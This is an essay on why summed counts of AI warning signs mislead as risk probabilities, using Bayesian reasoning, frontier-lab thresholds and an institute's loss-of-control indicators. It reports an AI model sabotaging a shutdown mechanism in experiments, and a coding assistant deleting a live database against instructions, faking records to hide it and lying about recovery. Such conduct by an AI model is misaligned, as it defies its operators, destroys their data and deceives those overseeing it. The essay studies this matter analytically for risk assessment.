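# Why additive tripwire scores mislead as early warnings of AI risk

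## Indicators, scores and probabilities

People watching for a danger often keep a list of events that would suggest it is coming. American intelligence analysts kept such lists during the Cold War to warn of a surprise attack, and researchers and policy institutes now keep them for artificial intelligence. Someone periodically marks the events that have happened, and an additive tripwire score is the total of those marks.

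A list of ten signs that AI systems are slipping out of human control might include a model disabling its own shutdown script during a test and a model copying itself to an outside server. If researchers have reported six of the ten signs after two years, the list's keepers might publish a score of "6/10". This score counts the signs reported. Readers may take it to mean that the danger is 60%, or that we are more than halfway to disaster, but the probability of disaster depends on several quantities that the list doesn't include.

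Thompson, in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, sorts fifty milestones on the way to superintelligence into achieved, partially achieved and not achieved. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, name seven warning signs and report that all seven have already appeared. They take no position on how high the risk now is, although seven out of seven would be the highest possible score if the signs were simply added up.

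An *indicator* is an observable event or result that the makers of a list name in advance because they expect it to be more likely if a given danger is developing. An indicator is a *hit* if observers have seen it and an *absence* if they looked for it and did not see it. A blank box on a checklist can mean either an absence or a test that nobody ran, and the two are very different as evidence. Intelligence analysts use similar terms. Grabo's textbook *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which draws on some twenty-five years of warning work for the US government, uses "indicator" for a step an adversary may take before attacking and "indication" for information that the step is under way.

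A *tripwire* is an indicator with a preset threshold and an intended response for when a measurement crosses it. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides for analysts, illustrates the threshold with a chart of foreign-currency reserves in which a horizontal line marks the warning level. The chart would become a tripwire if it also specified what to do when reserves reach the line. An *additive score* is a total made by counting hits or summing fixed points for them. The simplest kind is a count such as "six out of ten", but a score that awards three points for a model that copies itself and one point for a model that lies to a tester is also additive.

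### Calibration and discrimination

A score of 6/10 would mean a 60% chance of disaster only if the score were *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities matched observed frequencies. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) gives the usual test: of all the cases to which a forecaster gave a probability of about 0.80, the event should have happened in about 80%. Here are the records of two invented forecasters who each made 410 forecasts.

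| Probability stated | Forecasts by each | Events that happened, forecaster A | Events that happened, forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 200 | 10 (5%) | 2 (1%) |
| 20% | 100 | 21 (21%) | 6 (6%) |
| 50% | 60 | 29 (48%) | 12 (20%) |
| 80% | 50 | 41 (82%) | 21 (42%) |

Forecaster A is calibrated, allowing for chance. Forecaster B is far too alarmed, since events B calls 80% likely happen less than half the time. B's forecasts still have some value, because events happen more often when B gives them higher probabilities. This is *discrimination*, a score's ability to rank dangerous cases above safe ones, whether or not its numbers are right as probabilities.

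A score can rank every case correctly and still mislead anyone who reads it as a probability. Suppose a team scores 100 AI systems on the ten-sign list, and five of them later escape their operators' control. If those five scored 9 and the other ninety-five scored 6, the ranking is perfect. But a reader who takes 6 out of 10 to mean 60% would expect 57 escapes among the ninety-five systems, and none of them escaped. If the five had instead scored 6 and the rest 2, the ranking would still be perfect, but 60% would be too low because every system that scored 6 escaped.

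Medicine has real but less extreme cases of this. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, using a study of two million British patients. The scores discriminated almost equally well. By the usual measure, the chance that a score ranks a random patient who fell ill above a random patient who did not, QRISK2 scored 0.771 and Framingham 0.776. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

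Stated probabilities can also be too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from an intelligence unit against what later happened. The analysts were very good at telling events from non-events, with 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%, but their probabilities stayed too near the middle. Mandel and Barnes corrected most of this afterwards by relabelling the forecasts, so that a stated 75% became 90% and a stated 25% became 10%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

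That repair works in general. Zhu and Ebert, in notes on checking weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can always fix calibration but cannot make a forecast distinguish cases it could not already distinguish. If a tally of AI warning signs ranks cases well, its totals could therefore be converted into probabilities, but only with a large record of outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise check of calibration, and there have not been 200 AI catastrophes.

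Simulated failures are the nearest substitute for real ones. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models and found a correlation of 0.84 between the scores and the models' failure rates in contained simulations. This is evidence that the score ranks models roughly correctly, but it doesn't establish what probability of real harm corresponds to any given score.

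### Base rates and likelihood ratios

An example with one indicator shows where a probability comes from. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 AI projects are heading for a serious loss of control. The *base rate*, the probability of danger before checking any indicators, is then 5%. Suppose also that a warning sign appears in 60% of the dangerous projects and 20% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous projects | Safe projects | All projects | Share that is dangerous |
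| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit | 30 | 190 | 220 | 14% |
| Absence | 20 | 760 | 780 | 2.6% |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A hit raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 14%. The probability remains far below 60% because there are so many more safe projects than dangerous ones. Even a modest rate of false signs produces 190 hits from the safe projects, compared with 30 from the dangerous ones.

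The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the sign. It is how many times more probable an observation is if the danger is real than if it is not. The sign appears in 60% of dangerous projects and 20% of safe ones, so the ratio for a hit is 3. It is absent from 40% of dangerous projects and 80% of safe ones, so the ratio for an absence is 0.5. The ratio multiplies the odds, which are the number of dangerous projects to the number of safe ones. Before the test the odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Among the hits they are three times as high, at 30 to 190, or 3 to 19. Among the absences they are half as high, at 1 to 38.

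A ratio of 3 is fairly weak. By convention in medicine, a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 counts as strong evidence (Deeks and Altman, 2004, *Diagnostic tests 4*). The paper's example, heavy smoking as a sign of obstructive airway disease, shows that a sign can be strong evidence when present but nearly worthless when absent. Among patients with the disease, 28.4% had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for forty years or more, compared with only 1.4% of patients without it. The ratio is about 20, enough to raise a patient's probability of disease from 10% to 69%. Having smoked less than that has a ratio of 0.73, which lowers the probability only slightly.

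The likelihood ratio compares how likely a sign is if the danger is real with how likely it is if the danger is absent. Both matter equally, but list-makers tend to think about the first. Pherson Associates include the second in their definition of an indicator, which is a set of observations that would be very unlikely to occur together without the development it indicates. A sign that safe AI systems show as often as dangerous ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, so seeing it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, however sinister it sounds.

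Even experts find it hard to judge how likely a condition is from a sign of it. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) describes the best-known example. One woman in a hundred at a routine screening has breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and test positive, and 95 test positive without having cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or just under 8%. When a researcher put the problem to 100 physicians, 95 of them gave answers roughly ten times too high. Mandel thinks that many people who get this wrong confuse the chance of the sign given the disease with the chance of the disease given the sign. A reader who sees a common symptom of runaway AI and concludes that AI is probably running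 away makes the same mistake. Presenting the problem in whole numbers helps somewhat. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite estimates that about 4% of people solve such problems when given probabilities and about 24% when given whole numbers.

How likely a project is to be dangerous after a hit depends as much on the base rate as on the sign. If only 10 of the 1,000 projects are dangerous, the same test gives 6 hits from dangerous projects and 198 from safe ones, so a hit means a 3% chance of danger. If 300 are dangerous, a hit means a 56% chance. On a checklist with only this item, a hit would score 1/1 in every case.

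The base rate for breast cancer comes from records, but there are no such records for loss of control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing this risk as far more a predictive pursuit than an empirical science. Any base rate is therefore somebody's judgement, and the 5% used here is an assumption made for the arithmetic. The calculations from here on use the *ten-indicator example* as their standard case. In it, the base rate is still 5%, and each of the ten signs on the opening list has the same properties as the sign above, a 60% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not.

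### What an early warning must deliver

A person who has to act on a warning needs a probability, a time span for it, and enough lead time to do something. One of the forecasts that Mandel and Barnes checked included the first two: a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Without that precision, nobody can tell afterwards whether the warning was right. About a fifth of the unit's numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough.

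How likely an event is and how soon it will come are separate questions. Grabo distinguishes strategic warning from tactical warning. Strategic warning is a judgement that an attack is probable at some point, and it can come weeks or months ahead. Tactical warning comes when the attacking forces are already moving. The intelligence scholar Wirtz observes that policymakers have come to expect predictions of who will act, where, how, when and why, early enough to prevent it, and that analysts only sometimes manage this.

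The value of a warning depends on its lead time. Jablonski (2019), a presentation for actuaries, gives its top grade to indicators that provide information more than six months before the event, since that leaves room for a planned response. AI may allow less time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI systems operate faster than people can respond, so at the highest levels of danger the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment. A score that only counts tripwires gives an indicator that appears at that stage the same weight as one that appears two years earlier.

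The figure "6/10" alone has no time span or lead time, and anyone who reads it as a probability can err in either direction. Among the 1,000 projects, treating every hit as proof of danger raises 190 false alarms, and treating every absence as proof of safety misses 20 of the 50 dangerous projects. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of models for infections in dialysis patients, gives an example of each error. A stated risk of 60% when the true risk is 30% could lead doctors to remove a catheter unnecessarily, and a stated risk of 20% when the true risk is 50% could delay urgently needed treatment. Pherson Associates warn that a narrow or outdated warning list can give false comfort to the people who rely on it.

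A tally of warning signs can overstate or understate the danger, and a reader who has only the total cannot tell which, so they cannot correct for the error. The total is still informative, since a single hit in the example nearly triples the probability of danger, and further hits would ordinarily raise it more. The question is under what conditions a count of warning signs tracks the probability of harm closely enough for readers to rely on it.

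## What AI warning schemes count and how they combine it

Most organisations that publish warning signs for AI do not add them up. The leading AI companies each keep a short list of dangerous capabilities and respond when a model reaches any one of them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, places the evidence on a six-level scale, using rules that involve some counting. Composite indices do combine several inputs into one number. Anyone can also add up a list whose makers never meant it to be totalled, and the result then depends on choices the makers made for other reasons.

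### Capability thresholds

The companies' policies are built from promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and we will delay the model if they are not". Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls capability X a tripwire, a term he carries over from an earlier piece of his own. He sketches six, any one of which would call for strong safeguards:

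- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much more effective for each dollar spent
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
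- automating or dramatically accelerating research on AI itself

Karnofsky chose capabilities that might justify expensive precautions. His criteria included a plausible route to harm and either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. He left out some capabilities because another on the list would give early warning of them. Leaving them out is sensible when any one alarm is enough to start the response, but it makes the number of entries arbitrary. For example, chemical and biological weapons have two entries and persuasion has one, but that is no reason to think the weapons are twice as dangerous.

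Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, has four thresholds, each with its own response.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | Anthropic's planned response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy one capable of catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security |
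| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the rare specialist a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publish the systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices and the overall risk |
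| Automated research | Fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers | Log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment systematically and pursue ambitious security projects |

Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second requires both that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and that automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

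If A stands for replacing the staff, B for progress doubling and C for the doubling having the required cause, the rule is "A, or both B and C". A checklist that counts how many of the three are met would lose this structure. A model that meets only A and a model that meets only B both score 1/3, but only the first crosses the threshold, because in the second case progress might have doubled through more staff or more computing power.

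OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

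OpenAI's requirements for models with the same label can also differ. A model rated High for speeding up AI research needs stronger security controls. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally.

Counting crossings would therefore misrepresent the framework. Suppose a score counts six possible crossings, High and Critical in each of three categories. A model that reaches High in all three categories scores 3/6, while a model that reaches High and Critical in cybersecurity and nothing elsewhere scores 2/6. Under the framework, OpenAI could release the first model once its safeguards were good enough, but would have to halt further development of the second, lower-scoring model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

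In August 2026, OpenAI acted on a single threshold before establishing that its model had met it. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements. By September 1, it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

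OpenAI took some other measures that month for more than one reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the evidence about Astra, rapid progress in its internal research and an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company considered this evidence together, without using a score.

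The framework does contain rules that combine findings across categories. OpenAI separately studies whether a model can carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, which it calls long-range autonomy, and whether a model is able and inclined to undermine its own safeguards. Both matter more if the model also has High or Critical capabilities in any of the three main categories. For autonomy, the proposed response in that case is a report on safeguards against misalignment. For undermining safeguards, OpenAI must show that its safeguards are sufficient despite the behaviour it has discovered. For example, a model that is skilled at hacking and able to act alone might bypass the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. A sum would give each finding a fixed number of points whether or not the other was present.

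Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Karnofsky quotes one from 2024, for a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the company updated its framework in September 2025 to address misaligned models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

None of these three companies sums its thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to prepare tests for the next safety level in advance, explaining that its capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It now makes a written argument about the overall risk in Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. In each report, it has to assess the risk each threat poses after safeguards, then the overall risk, then whether the benefits justify that risk.

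The companies make correspondingly limited claims for their thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High and Critical as thresholds that map to specific operational commitments, which are actions the company will take when a model crosses one. Crossing a threshold implies no particular probability of disaster, and a reader who learns that a model has crossed two thresholds still has to find out which two.

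### The Institute's indicators and levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote the Institute's framework for loss of control, a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They adapt the methods of military warning analysis and propose seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to comply.
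- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable users or settings with weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or by leaving things out.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operator allows.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to give good results in training.
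- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over the course of deployment.

Goal misgeneralisation is the least obvious of these. The paper's example is a video-game agent whose training levels always had a coin at the far right. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept running right. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which in training looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

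The framework separates indicators from indications much as Grabo does, and it treats any documented case in a laboratory or in real use as an indication. For example, self-preservation is an indicator, and one indication of it is a set of controlled experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. An indicator becomes a hit with its first indication, so a count of hits adds one point whether the evidence is one experiment or a thousand real incidents. Since all seven indicators are already hits, the count would stay at 7/7 however much worse the evidence became.

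The Institute's warning levels avoid this problem by also considering where the behaviour appears, how often, in what combinations and with what damage.

| Level | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use; behaviour in deployment remains sporadic |
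| 3, high | Multiple real incidents with consistent patterns; two or more indicators together in the same system or context; and/or behaviour that was sporadic becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems able to operate outside their intended limits while actively undermining safety mechanisms |
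| 5, emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system successfully pursuing misaligned goals on its own, with cascading effects |

Under these rules the level can move in the opposite direction from the count. If each of the seven indicators had appeared in only one laboratory study, the count would be 7/7 and the level would be 1. If the only indicator anyone had seen was a single system seizing computing resources, but nobody could stop that system and it was doing damage on a national scale, the count would be 1/7 and the level would be 5.

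Levels 3 and 4 do depend on a count, but only of indicators that appear together. The Institute treats two or more in the same system or context as a sign that the behaviours are converging. A plain tally gives 2/7 whether one system deceives its operators and another resists shutdown, or a single system does both. The Institute's rule separates these cases. The second is more worrying because a system that can hide what it is doing has a better chance of resisting shutdown.

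However, the rules are hard to apply because they join conditions with semicolons and "and/or". It is not always clear whether one condition is enough or several must hold. This matters for incidents like one the authors describe from 2025, in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. The authors link this behaviour to three of their indicators: deception, self-preservation and scheming. They also call the event isolated and quickly contained.

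They give the incident no level, and a reader could defend three. As an isolated incident in real use, it fits Level 2. It combines at least two indicators in one system, which fits Level 3. It also involved three indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm, so it reaches Level 4 if any one of that level's conditions is enough. If Level 4 requires widespread incidents as well, it falls short. (Filing one incident under three indicators raises a separate difficulty about whether it is really three pieces of evidence.)

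The authors present the levels mainly as a way to communicate, comparing them to Britain's terrorism threat levels and to DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness. They hope a shared scale will help companies and governments agree on responses before a crisis. But the framework doesn't yet attach a particular response to each level, and in that respect the levels are less complete as tripwires than the companies' thresholds. The authors leave detailed mitigation strategies to later publications.

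The levels also don't measure probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national security priority, but they don't connect that figure to any level. They developed the framework mainly from four closed-door discussions among specialists, along with interviews and two crisis exercises. These are reasonable ways to learn what experts worry about, but they can't show how often Level 3 leads to disaster. The authors decline to judge how high the risk is now, so they don't assign a current level.

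### Composite indices

A composite index, such as Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform or the business school IMD's AI Safety Clock, gives a single number or reading for the risk. Its makers must choose the inputs, the weight of each and a formula for combining them, and the formula can matter as much as the data.

A hypothetical index has two inputs, each scored from 0 to 100. One measures how dangerous a model's capabilities are, and the other measures how weak its safeguards are. Model R is very capable and well protected, with scores of 90 and 10. Model S scores 50 on both.

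| Formula | Model R | Model S | Which looks worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, equal weights | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Average, 70% of the weight on capabilities | 66 | 50 | R |
| Average, 30% of the weight on capabilities | 34 | 50 | S |
| Product, divided by 100 | 9 | 25 | S |
| Higher of the two | 90 | 50 | R |

Every row uses the same measurements, but the right formula depends on how the harm would come about. If a disaster requires both a dangerous capability and a gap in the safeguards, multiplying makes sense, because a score near zero on either one keeps the result low. Averaging is wrong in that case, because a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Taking the higher score makes sense when either danger alone could cause the harm. Of these formulas, it is the closest to the companies' rule that crossing a single threshold triggers a response.

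Anthropic's definition of faster AI progress includes a simple example of multiplication. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, because each unit of computing power also achieves three times as much. Adding the two threes would give six, which does not correspond to anything real. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain. Anthropic uses the combined gain to measure the pace of progress, not risk.

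Readers who make their own index from someone else's categories face the same choices, often without noticing. Thompson's list of fifty milestones on the way to superintelligence, for example, has a category for partial achievement. Suppose a list of that length had 20 milestones achieved, 20 partially achieved and 10 not achieved. The total is 40% if partial achievement counts for nothing, 60% if it counts for half and 80% if it counts in full. The reader's choice of how to count partial achievement can therefore double the total, and none of these figures is the probability of superintelligence.

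Averaging ordered labels can lead to a similar mistake. The first version of OpenAI's framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. If these are numbered from 1 to 4, a model rated Low, Low and Critical averages 2, the same as a model rated Medium in all three categories. The average hides the Critical rating, which matters most. It also treats the step from Low to Medium as equal to the step from High to Critical, though the labels don't imply this. OpenAI has since removed the lower two levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that one could argue the removed levels had no function, since every model OpenAI would create is at least Low in every category.

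Presenting an index as a measure of risk is a stronger claim than presenting it as a trigger or a warning colour. A trigger is useful if it prompts the right action, and a colour is useful if people understand it. A measure of risk should rise when danger rises, and its makers need evidence that it does. "Minutes to midnight" is easier to defend as a way of getting attention than as a measure, because a minute on such a clock doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of risk.

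### The case for publishing warning signs in advance

Despite these problems, it is useful to write down warning signs before they appear. A public list lets outsiders compare what has happened with the signs listed in advance. It also makes a warning harder to explain away. People who have invested heavily in a model have a strong incentive to decide that a dangerous ability is less dangerous than they had thought once the model shows it.

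Astra is the best example so far. OpenAI published its definition of Critical cyber capability in April 2025, sixteen months before it suspected that a model had reached that level. In August 2026 the company could dispute whether Astra met the definition but could not easily argue that such a model needed no special precautions. OpenAI reports that tightening security after the Hugging Face incident and for models like Astra brought great cost and delays to its research. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

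Karnofsky also argues that naming a dangerous capability in advance lets a company start early on the safeguards it will require, without slowing down models that fall well short of it. Some safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft by a determined attacker, may take a long time to build. He accepts that the early thresholds were educated guesses, but argues that thorough research could take years, during which AI might pass the point at which the safeguards were needed.

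The Institute's staff ran two crisis exercises and found that policymakers understood much less about loss of control than AI researchers did. Its scale from 0 to 5 gives the two groups a common vocabulary, even if nobody knows the probability that goes with each level.

All of these benefits come from naming the signs and, in the companies' case, the responses beforehand. None of them requires a total.

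In practice, "settled in advance" is a matter of degree. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated research, and one changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anyone comparing a count from February with a count from August would have to check that the items still meant the same thing. Anthropic does publish an explanation with each change, and a badly worded threshold is worth fixing. OpenAI (2026) described its own framework in May as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August the company announced that it would revise the framework.

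The companies also assess themselves. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that the Risk Reports increase transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy requires outside review in some cases, including when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions.

Finally, a list can only warn of the dangers it includes. Karnofsky includes persuasion among his six tripwires, while OpenAI handles it outside the Preparedness Framework, so a breakthrough in persuasion would cross a tripwire on Karnofsky's list but change nothing on OpenAI's. The LessWrong commentary objects that OpenAI also stopped treating "unknown unknowns" as a category of threat and will now revise the framework once such threats become known. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their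 own field, where they expect that future AI might escape control in unforeseen ways. A low score on any of these lists could mean that there is little danger, or that the danger is one the list omits.

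## When adding points gives the right probability

Under certain conditions, a total of fixed points converts exactly into a probability. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so points equal to the logarithms of those ratios can be added.

### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Let D mean that the danger is real, and let E be a piece of evidence, such as a hit. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of danger and of safety once the evidence is in:

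P(D given E) = P(D) × P(E given D) ÷ P(E)

P(not D given E) = P(not D) × P(E given not D) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second turns the probabilities into odds. P(E) cancels, which leaves the rule that applied to the 1,000 projects:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Now suppose there are ten pieces of evidence. They are *conditionally independent* if, once it is given whether the danger is real, one of them tells us nothing further about another. Among dangerous projects, for example, those whose models lie to testers would be no more likely than the rest to have models that resist shutdown, and the same would hold among safe projects. The ten likelihood ratios (LR) then simply multiply, and taking logarithms of both sides gives a sum:

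log odds after = log odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LR₁₀

The points for each sign are the logarithm of its ratio. They are positive when the ratio is above 1, negative when it is below 1, and zero when dangerous and safe projects show the sign equally often.

The statistician I. J. Good called these points the *weight of evidence*. His *Weight of Evidence* compares them to weights on the scales of justice, with evidence for a hypothesis in one pan and evidence against it in the other. The philosopher Charles Peirce had used the phrase in 1878. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) recounts that Alan Turing arrived at the same quantity in 1940 or 1941, without knowing of Peirce, while working on enemy ciphers. The codebreakers wrote their scores on tens of thousands of sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so Turing named the unit the ban and a tenth of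 it the deciban. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and three roughly double them.

Turing's declassified wartime paper, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), explains the method with the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. Turing supposes that one man in five dies of it, so the odds start at 1 to 4. All the statistics in the example are made up.

| What we know about the man | Share of heart-failure deaths | Share of other deaths | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
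| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |

The three facts total 18.1 decibans. Odds of 1 to 4 equal −6 decibans, which brings the total to 12.1. That is odds of about 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

The codebreakers' scores could also go down. To test a guess at part of a key, Turing decoded a column of letters with it and scored each letter, in half-decibans, by how common it is in English. In one column of nine letters, three S's together added 17 points, an A added 7 and an O added 5. A C and a W subtracted 5 points each, a V subtracted 10 and a Q subtracted 26. The total was −17, which cut the odds that the guess was right to about a seventh of their previous value. Turing noted that the letters were not quite independent, but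 considered treating them as independent a useful approximation.

People also arrive at sums like these without the theory. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) points out how closely the ad hoc scoring scheme of INTERNIST-1, an early program for medical diagnosis, resembles adding log likelihood ratios. A tally of AI warning signs could in principle be a sum of this kind too, if it met five conditions:

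- The signs are conditionally independent.
- The points for each sign are proportional to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.
- An absence subtracts points.
- The total includes a term for the base rate.
- The scorer converts the total into a probability with a curve, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability.

Suppose a score gives three points to a model that copies itself and one point to a model that lies to a tester. For the total to give the right probability, the likelihood ratio for copying must be the cube of the ratio for lying, not three times it. If lying has a ratio of 2, copying must have a ratio of 8.

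The absence of a sign has its own likelihood ratio, so it needs its own points. *Weights of Evidence Method*, which describes a technique that began in medical diagnosis, gives each symptom two weights, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. Good illustrates this with a loaded die that lands on six a third of the time. Each six adds 3 decibans to the case that the die is loaded, and every other number subtracts about 1. Someone who counted only the sixes would eventually conclude that even a fair die was loaded.

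Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A published checklist has fixed points, which are exact only if the signs are independent. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives a more general formula that is exact even when they are not, because the weight of each new piece of evidence depends on the pieces already counted. For example, if one sign almost always accompanies another, it adds almost nothing once the other has appeared.

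### The ten-indicator example

In the ten-indicator example, the base rate is 5%, so the odds start at 1 to 19. Each hit multiplies them by 3 and each absence multiplies them by 0.5. With six hits and four absences, the calculation is:

1/19 × 3⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 729/304, or odds of about 2.4 to 1

These odds equal a probability of 71%. In decibans, the base rate contributes −12.8, the six hits 28.6 and the four absences −12.0. The total of 3.8 gives the same odds.

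Each additional hit multiplies the odds by 6, because it replaces a factor of 0.5 for an absence with a factor of 3 for a hit. The probability for each count is below, with two other base rates for comparison.

| Hits out of ten | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, base rate 0.5% | Probability, base rate 5% | Probability, base rate 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
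| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.6% | 6% | 35% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 4% | 29% | 76% |
| 6 | 46 | 19% | 71% | 95% |
| 7 | 273 | 58% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 1,640 | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

At the 5% base rate, a reader who took the share of indicators triggered as the probability of danger would overestimate it at some scores and underestimate it at others. The probability is 6% when 40% of the indicators are triggered and 71% when 60% are. Going from 40% to 60% takes only two more indicators, but it multiplies the odds of danger by 36.

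We can see where this jump comes from by counting projects. Of 10,000 projects, 500 are dangerous and average six hits, and the other 9,500 are safe and average two. About 56 dangerous projects and 837 safe ones have exactly four hits. About 125 dangerous projects and only 52 safe ones have exactly six, because six hits is typical of a dangerous project but very unusual for a safe one.

Finding only a few of the signs can be reassuring. A project with three of the ten signs has a 1% chance of being dangerous, down from the 5% it started with, because a dangerous project would probably have shown more. A project with one hit and nine absences has a 0.03% chance, whereas the same hit raised the probability to 14% when it was the only sign anyone had checked.

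How much a hit changes the probability also depends on how many hits there already are. Going from five hits to six adds 42 percentage points, while going from nine to ten adds less than a fifth of a point. So no conversion that adds a fixed number of percentage points per hit can work.

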